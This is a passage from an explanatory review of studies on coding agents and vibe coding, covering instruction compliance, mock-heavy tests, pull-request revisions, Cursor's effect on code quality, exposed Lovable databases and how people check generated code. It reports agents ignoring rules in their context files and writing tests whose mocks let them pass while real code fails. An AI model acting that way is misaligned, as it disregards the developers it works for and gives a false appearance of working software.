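On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, commits made by coding agents often list the agent as author or co-author. Researchers can therefore collect thousands of agents' changes afterwards, and the project's history usually contains the context file in force at the time.

### Rules that agents always or never follow

*Do They Do as They Are Told?*, which reported the mean compliance rate of 59.8% in real projects, used this kind of record. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues compared 621 versions of context files from 268 repositories with the 6,541 commits that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made while those versions were in force. The context files came from a collection published in 2025, so most of the models behind these commits are probably old now.

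A small language model picked out 14,902 possible instructions from the files. The researchers kept the 6,552 that it classified as explicit, concrete and checkable in the finished files. "Run the linter" doesn't qualify, because the code doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

For each remaining instruction, a second model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, one obeying the instruction and one breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions. Only 2,053 of these instructions applied to a real commit, because the others concerned types of file that no agent changed while the instruction was in force.

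Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some but not all. Very few instructions therefore had a compliance rate near the 59.8% average.

Part of this split is just arithmetic. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But among the 819 instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents still followed 86.2% either always or never. If they had an independent 59.8% chance of following any instruction each time, that share would be at most

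0.598⁵ + 0.402⁵ ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. So compliance seems to depend much more on the instruction than on luck. Tang's controlled runs had a similar pattern. A developer who checks three rules and finds that the agent followed them all therefore learns little about the rest of the file.

The scripts may exaggerate the split, though. One of the researchers compared 94 accepted scripts with their instructions and found that 67 (71.3%) checked what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. Such a script can fail every commit, including those that follow the actual rule.

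Other errors inflate measured compliance. When a commit contained nothing relevant to check, 62.3% of the accepted scripts reported that the agent had complied. The researchers tried to prevent this by running each script only on commits that changed the right type of file, but a rule about one Python file could still count as followed when the agent had changed a different one. Both kinds of error can repeat from commit to commit, which would make instructions look as if they were always or never followed, whatever the agent did. Voria and colleagues could not determine which kind has the larger effect, so the true average could be above or below 59.8%.

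Agents followed instructions about testing less often (49.2% on average) than instructions about how to write the code itself (63.6%). Copilot followed its instructions more often (66.0%) than Claude Code did (52.2%). Both gaps are small compared with the variation between instructions, but they remained statistically significant when the researchers dropped instructions with fewer than three, and then fewer than five, relevant commits. Codex averaged 51.2%, but its gap with Copilot did not remain significant under these checks. The comparison between agents doesn't adjust for what their context files asked for, so Copilot may have had easier instructions.

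The researchers did not observe what the agents would do without each rule, as *Harness-IF* did to identify its against-default rules. Their results therefore can't show how much of the non-compliance comes from defaults, or how much of the compliance comes from following the rules. A rule to name Python functions in lower case with underscores would probably get 100% compliance even if the agent never loaded the file, because that is the usual style.

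### Mocks in agents' tests

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined a more specific habit, coding agents' use of mocks in tests. A mock is a stand-in that a test uses instead of a real part of the program, such as a pretend database that returns a prepared answer. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a passing test shows only that the code works with the mock. If a field is named project_id in the real database but projectId in the mock, the test can pass while the program fails.

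One study analysed 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects, including 48,563 commits by agents. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for everyone else. When they changed tests, agents also added mocks more often, in 36% of those commits compared with 26%.

Agents might have worked mainly in projects that need more mocks, so Hora and Robbes also made the comparison within projects. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the typical rates were 36% for agents and 28% for others. In the 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, they were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference. Agents therefore seem to use mocks only modestly more than others do. The true gap may be larger, because some of the other commits probably contain unlabelled AI-written code.

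Two projects in the data had opposite rules about mocks. The context file of browser-use, a tool that lets models operate a web browser, includes the rule "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for the language model. Agents added mocks in only five commits there, although two of those seem to fall outside the exception. In Home Assistant, a home-automation program, the rule is to mock outside services, and 61 of the agents' 87 test commits added mocks. The projects differ in too many other ways to attribute this contrast to the rules alone, but it fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a clear rule often overrides a default.

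Most projects don't have such a rule. A GitHub search in October 2025 returned 112,000 CLAUDE.md files, of which 102,000 mentioned tests and about 13,000 mentioned mocks.

### Revisions to agents' pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept, revise or reject. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between late February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers made without it in the same 157 projects.

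| | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Accepted requests that needed revision | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| Median revision commits, where needed | 2 | 2 |
| Median lines added at first submission | 48 | 24 |

Projects accepted Claude Code's pull requests less often than the developers' own, but the accepted ones did not need detectably more revision. Of the 214 accepted Claude Code pull requests that were revised, 47.7% had bugs fixed, 29.0% had documentation changed, 27.1% were restructured and 23.4% had style corrections. Many needed more than one kind of change. Watanabe and colleagues did not categorize the revisions to the developers' own pull requests, so it isn't clear whether bugs were a bigger problem in the agent's code.

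Some of the bug fixes made the code stricter about errors. In one project, a failed file operation had produced only a warning, and the fix made it stop the program. The original behavior was a milder form of the hidden errors that Davis and DAPLab found.

The 83.8% acceptance rate overstates how often Claude Code's first attempt was good enough, because developers chose which jobs to give it and could repair or discard its work before anyone else saw it. So the rate is not an estimate of w, the probability of an acceptable result in the break-even calculation. Claude also co-authored at least one revision in 41.1% of the revised pull requests, so the revisions were not all human work.

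### Before and after Cursor

Projects can accept many reasonable changes and still become harder to work on. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect by following 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption by the first commit containing a Cursor configuration file.

A simple comparison of before and after would be misleading, because projects also speed up and slow down for other reasons. The researchers therefore chose 1,380 projects with no sign of Cursor as a comparison group. They matched the two groups on programming language, age and recent activity, including month-by-month activity over the previous half year. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group:

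effect = change in Cursor projects − change in comparison projects

For example, suppose the Cursor projects go from 1,000 new lines a month to 1,500, while the others go from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect is 500 − 200 = 300 lines a month. The study instead used a statistical model to predict what each Cursor project would have done without Cursor, then averaged the gaps between the predictions and the actual results.

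| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (could be chance) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Automatic warnings | +30.3% |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% (could be chance) |
| Complexity | +41.6% |

The warnings come from a program that scans code for possible bugs, security holes and maintenance problems. It also calculates complexity, a score for how hard the code is to understand.

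The gain in speed was short-lived. Commits rose by an estimated 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and the number of lines added initially rose several-fold. After two months, neither measure was detectably higher than it would have been without Cursor, but warnings and complexity stayed higher. A one-month trial would have recorded the large early gain in speed but not these later results.

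Much of the increase in warnings seems to come from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for each project's growth, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. So the code was probably not much worse line for line, though it was somewhat harder to follow. The trial by Borg and colleagues also found no clear difference in code quality.

It's less clear why the projects slowed down again. He and colleagues found that greater complexity tends to reduce how much code a project adds later. But they estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's benefit, far more than the 42% they measured. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Some gain in speed remained in months when someone was still editing a project's Cursor rules, which fits that explanation.

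Cursor may not have caused all of the initial burst, either. A team might try a new tool just as it starts a large piece of work, and the project would add a lot of code for a month or two even without the tool. Matching projects on their past activity can't rule this out. Many of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the results don't show the effect of using AI compared with using none.

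A later study of coding agents, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), used the same method and found a similar pattern. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Large gains in speed appeared only in projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, and those gains came mostly at the start.

Written rules may reduce the loss of quality after a project adopts agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports a smaller loss in projects that keep rules and other AI configuration in their repositories. But teams that write such rules may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain the difference.

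### Databases that anyone can read

Open-source projects usually have someone who can reject a bad change. A person who builds an application with Lovable, a service that makes web applications from typed requests, can put it online without anyone else looking at it.

Many Lovable applications keep their data in Supabase, a database service that the visitor's browser contacts directly. The browser uses a key that any visitor can copy, so the data has to be protected by row-level security, a set of database rules about which rows each person may read or change. If those rules are missing, a stranger can use the key to retrieve a whole table of customers.

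In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) says that he and others discovered on 20 March 2025 that Lovable applications often lacked secure rules. According to a social media post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), 170 of 1,645 applications scanned (about 10%) had databases that anyone could read. The exposed data included email addresses, payment details and API keys, which give access to other online services. The public record of the flaw, in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and states that attackers could also change the data.

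Lovable disputes the finding, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Customers may agree to this, but someone who can't program may not know that a database needs access rules. An application without those rules still works, like the insecure features in SusVibes, so trying it out won't reveal the problem. The owner logs in and sees the right records whether or not strangers can see them too.

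If a customer's request doesn't mention access rules, the result depends on the defaults of the model and the platform. A database that refused all access until someone wrote a rule would make the omission obvious in the first trial run, but an agent might then write a rule that lets everyone in.

Professional developers don't often give agents security rules either. Voria and colleagues cite a study of 2,300 context files, of which only 14.5% specified anything about security.

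### Larger scans in 2026

In November 2026, the Hamburg security company Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt published a much larger scan, which showed that the problem persisted. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), they found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public archive of web pages collected between December 2025 and September 2026, then checked the 34,545 that used Supabase.

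| Result | Projects | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in | 24,664 | 71% |
| Records included email addresses | 7,403 | 21% |

The exposed records included more than 80,000 profiles from a forum and over 200,000 chat messages.

Many sites have good reasons to send records to everyone, so the 71% is not a rate of security failures. A shop, for example, has to show its products to people who haven't logged in, and some of the email addresses may be public contact details. The figures could also miss tables that an attacker would have to request separately, because they count only what a page sent on the first visit. For these reasons, the rise from 10% in the first scan to 21% in this one doesn't show that Lovable's applications became less secure.

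The security company RedAccess also searched for applications made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. It found about 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other assets, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive company information, according to Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026). One belonged to a shipping company and listed which vessels were going to which ports.

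WIRED reported a lower figure for the same research, according to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*. More than 5,000 applications had almost no access controls, and close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data. That is about 0.5% of the 380,000 items, compared with 1.3% in the other account. Both shares are far below the rates for Lovable, perhaps because many of the items had no database to expose.

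Reading an application's code can reveal vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet, whereas a search from outside finds only the data it can reach. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports 1,186 vulnerabilities in vibe-coded applications. The largest group was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't and affected 64% of the applications.

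Small applications averaged 2.13 vulnerabilities and the largest averaged 12.38. But the small ones had almost four times as many per thousand lines, so a program isn't safe just because it is short.

The scans of Lovable and similar services found that exposed data is common among vibe-coded applications, but not how much of the problem comes from vibe coding. People also leave databases open when they write the code themselves, and the scans did not measure how often that happens.

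### Whether anyone read the code

A repository records who submitted a change and who accepted it, but rarely whether either of them read it. In Watanabe and colleagues' data, the median time from submission to acceptance was 1.23 hours for Claude Code's pull requests and 1.04 hours for the others. In an hour, a reviewer could read 48 new lines several times or accept them unread. A Cursor configuration file shows only that someone set up the tool, not how much of the generated code they checked.

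A professional could have read all the code of a Lovable application with an open database and still overlooked the problem, because the fault is a missing rule. The open database therefore doesn't prove that nobody read the code. To measure the effect of skipping review, researchers would have to watch each application's builder work or ask how they worked.

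## How people work when they vibe code

Within weeks of Karpathy's post, programmers were filming themselves vibe coding. In *Vibe Coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) listed 35 such videos from YouTube and Twitch and analysed five in detail, about eight and a half hours in total. They chose videos with few cuts, a realistic project and a programmer who thought aloud. Two of the five show the same project, so the results describe only four people. One made an animated diagram, one added features to a gaming website, one extended a program for chatting about a code base, and one built a service that helps international students apply for jobs.

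All four worked in a similar cycle. They chose a small goal, prompted the model, looked over the code, accepted or rejected it, and tried the program. If something was wrong, they prompted again or fixed it by hand. They repeated this until they were satisfied or had changed the goal.

The programmers rarely read the code line by line. They glanced at how much the model had added and removed, its comments, and the names of the functions it used. One programmer accepted a large set of changes within two seconds because he could tell it was what he wanted. He also rejected code that called nonexistent functions, so a quick look can catch real mistakes, but it is much less likely to catch a missing access rule or a login page that leaks information through its timing.

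None of the four was vibe coding in the narrow sense, because they all looked at the code at least briefly. Sarkar and Drosos included any session that the programmer called vibe coding. When the gaming-site programmer said she would review a change before releasing it, a viewer objected that "code review is not vibe coding".

The programmers usually switched to manual work when a change was quicker to make than to describe. The gaming-site programmer sometimes raced the model to find the right place in the code, and stopped it if she got there first. The programmers also finished code that was nearly right and removed features they hadn't asked for. The diagram maker, however, refused to fix an error himself because he wanted to follow Karpathy's method.

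Expertise mattered most when something broke. When the job-application program showed a blank screen, its developer opened the browser's error console and found the failing part. Later he saw that the program was trying to connect to the wrong database, and he knew which settings file to edit. Someone who couldn't program might have been able to tell the model only that the page was blank.

An early choice by the model could also affect later work. In a video outside the main five, a user building an exchange-rate application asked for historical data, and the model wrote a lookup for one date at a time. The user had wanted a range of dates but accepted this. When the user later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the program, the new code again fetched a single date. The user blamed the earlier code, which is plausible, since Zhu and colleagues found that agents readily copy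 the code around them.

Having an audience may have changed how these people worked. One said "let's just wing it" and skipped a test, apparently to keep the video moving. They also had a reason to look skilled, so they may have inspected more code than they would have in private.

### Professionals at work

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) studied developers working without a streaming audience. Between August and October 2025, the researchers observed 13 developers over Zoom for 45 minutes each and then interviewed them. The developers had 3 to 25 years of professional experience and chose their own tasks.

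Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made, mostly on kinds of work they knew well. Three others, all on unfamiliar tasks, watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour without necessarily reading the code. Two of these three stopped the agent from installing extra packages. The last developer did the coding himself and used the agent to explain the existing program.

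Reviewing unfamiliar code takes longer and probably catches less, so the three had some reason to skip it. But they were also the least likely to notice a subtle fault without a review. The paper's title is a little too strong, since these three came fairly close to vibe coding.

The developers also limited how much the agent did at once. Two had plans with at least 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

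For the survey, the researchers emailed 4,141 GitHub users who had been active in AI-related projects, and analysed 99 responses from experienced developers. On average, they said they had to change the agent's code about half the time. They still rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6. The researchers also counted how many respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents.

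| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple jobs | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Boilerplate | 25 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Fitting code into an existing program | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Producing code that needs no checking | 5 | 23 |

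These opinions match Karpathy's experience in 2025, when he delegated nanochat's report generator but not its unusual gradient routine. They also fit DAPLab's finding that agents often got business rules wrong. The favourable count for tests is less convincing, because Luu found that people who care about testing thought poorly of the tests models write by default.

The counts come from written answers to open questions, so a low number may only mean that few people thought to mention a task. Only 6% of the people invited responded, and the researchers sought out people interested in AI. Huang and colleagues also note that agents have since improved, so the tasks that suit them may have changed, and people may have less need to read every line of code.

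### What people say about checking

For *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) extracted 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources. Of the 132 accounts about quality checks, 36% described skipping them, 29% described manual tests or edits, 18% described trusting the code without checking, and 10% described asking the AI to check its own work. Quick success appeared in 64% of the accounts of the experience, while 68% of the accounts of code quality described the code as fast but flawed.

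These percentages are shares of passages, not of people, and some passages are general comments by journalists or other observers. The selection rules also excluded experienced developers who checked their code carefully. The review therefore shows that people skip checks and know the code may be flawed, but not how common this is.

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), a later survey by the same researchers, at least allows comparisons between groups. It covered 162 people who vibe code, 54 each of non-developers, novices and professionals, recruited through the paid research site Prolific. About 45% of the professionals said they always check generated code before using it, and a similar share of the novices said they often do. The only people who reported never checking were non-developers.

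The participants also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the median answers to some of them:

| Statement, shortened | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could not have built this software otherwise | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| I let the AI write most or all of the code | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The code is often fragile or has errors | 4 | 3 | 4 |
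| I test or review the code carefully | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All three groups had the same median for careful testing or review, and the small differences could easily be chance. This doesn't fit well with their different answers about how often they check. One explanation is that the groups mean different things by a careful check. A non-developer may mean clicking through every page, while a professional may mean reading the changes and running tests.

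The observations support this explanation, because even experienced programmers reviewed code in very different ways. Sarkar and Drosos saw a two-second glance, while some of the developers Huang and colleagues studied read every change. In METR's first trial, 75% of developers said they read every line of generated code, but they may have overstated this, since they also misjudged whether AI had saved them time. People can also understate how much they review. The job-application developer described vibe coding as not really digging into the code, but he regularly read it and compared it with documentation.

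None of these studies compared a person's survey answers with a recording of their work. The share among observed developers was 69% (nine of 13), well above the 45% of surveyed professionals who said they always check. This doesn't mean that people understate their checking, because the observed developers knew that a researcher was watching, and many were working on software for their jobs.

### When something breaks

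The groups in the survey differed most clearly in how they responded when the code failed. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of debugging, and more likely than both other groups to give up because they couldn't understand the code. But they were about as aware as professionals that the code might be faulty. Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap", since people who know about a risk may still lack the skill to deal with it.

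Prompting again can be a reasonable response. The experienced programmers in the videos did it too, but if it failed they could look for the cause and tell the model what to change. Huang and colleagues describe Chou and colleagues' study of livestreams, in which a nonprofessional user pasted 31 error messages in a row. Newer agents may repair more of these errors without help, but they have no error message to work from when a program runs normally and gives the wrong discount.

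Fawzy and colleagues also tested whether the differences came from the groups themselves or from practice, by estimating how each factor changed the odds of a higher answer with the others held fixed. Each step up their scale of weekly coding without AI raised the odds of checking more often by 15% and lowered the odds of agreeing more strongly about prompting instead of debugging by 15%. Being a professional made no detectable difference once practice was taken into account.

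That suggests hours of ordinary coding matter more than a job title, but professionals also code the most, so the survey can't separate the two well. A professional's odds of checking more often could be from 0.83 to 2.34 times a non-developer's. No factor clearly predicted giving up on debugging.

The labels are also uncertain. Of 96 people who classified their experience twice, about four weeks apart, 26% chose a different group the second time. Just over half of the non-developers reported doing at least some coding without AI, so many were probably not complete beginners. Most participants used ChatGPT, so their answers may not describe people who work mainly with coding agents.

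### Which skills predict success

Someone who can't read code may still be good at telling a model what to build. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested this with 100 university students in Zurich. Unlike the programmers in the videos, these students could see only the application that Claude Sonnet 4 built from their typed requests, not its code.

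Each student had three timed tasks. In one, they explored a sample application and reproduced it, and in another they added features to an existing one. The third used an application with deliberately meaningless labels, so that the model couldn't guess its purpose. A grader who didn't know who had made each application then scored its features. The students also took three tests:

- 12 questions on computer science, which used no particular programming language
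- an essay of 300 to 450 words explaining a technical concept to a non-expert
- 16 questions on general reasoning

Computer science scores had a correlation of 0.39 with success at vibe coding, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.35 for reasoning and 0.29 for writing. People who reason well might do better at everything, so the researchers also calculated the correlations with reasoning held fixed. For computer science c, vibe coding v and reasoning g, the formula is

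r(c, v | g) = (r_cv − r_cg × r_vg) / √((1 − r_cg²)(1 − r_vg²))

= (0.386 − 0.417 × 0.352) / √((1 − 0.417²)(1 − 0.352²)) ≈ 0.28

The same calculation for writing gives 0.19, which could be due to chance (p = 0.066). The reasoning test was short and not very consistent, so adjusting for its scores probably removed only part of the effect of general ability. Together, computer science and writing scores accounted for only about 21% of the variation in success.

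The students could not use their computer science knowledge to read or edit the code, but it may have helped them split a program into parts or describe exactly how it should behave. An expert graded their prompts without seeing their results, and these grades had a correlation of 0.48 with success, higher than any of the test scores did. Better writers tended to write better prompts, which could explain about half of the link between writing skill and success.

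Students who used language models more often did slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.26. They also wrote weaker essays, so people who struggle with writing may use these models more. Thorgeirsson and colleagues can't tell whether this explains the result, or whether a computer science course would make anyone better at vibe coding, because they measured existing skills and did not assign any training.

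### Can non-programmers get reliable software?

The students in Zurich scored 45% of the available marks on average. The researchers had built the sample applications with the same tool, so the model could produce them. Several students ran out of time when they were close to a correct result and might have done better without a time limit. But all the students had taken an introductory computer science course and had used language models for programming before. They also had a working example to copy, which most vibe coders don't have, and the grader judged only how the application behaved.

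Newer models still make mistakes when a program grows over several requests. *FlowCheck* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable by having each build four applications, such as a shop with promotional codes, and then add features, restructure the code and change a feature. It found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system. The study used fixed prompts and did not ask for repairs, so these are failures a user would have to notice, and a careful user might end up with fewer.

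No study here observed people without programming experience building software and then tested its reliability. Sarkar and Drosos studied only programmers, Huang and colleagues chose experienced developers, and Fawzy and colleagues relied on self-reports. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review with searches up to September 2026, found 146 sources directly about vibe coding, of which only 58 were empirical studies or tool evaluations. The review rates 42 of its 60 findings as strong, but the rating measures how well the sources support a finding, not whether vibe coding works. It leaves the effect of safeguards and long-term maintenance to future research.

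On this evidence, non-programmers can make useful small programs, but they can't count on them to be reliable. They are most likely to succeed when any serious fault would be visible on the screen and a mistake would do little harm. They can improve their odds by writing down what the program should do before they ask for it, as *FlowCheck* did, and then testing each case. A shop owner who can't program could find DAPLab's discount error this way, but wouldn't discover that strangers can read the customer database. Finding that takes someone who knows to look for it, or a service that tests for it automatically.
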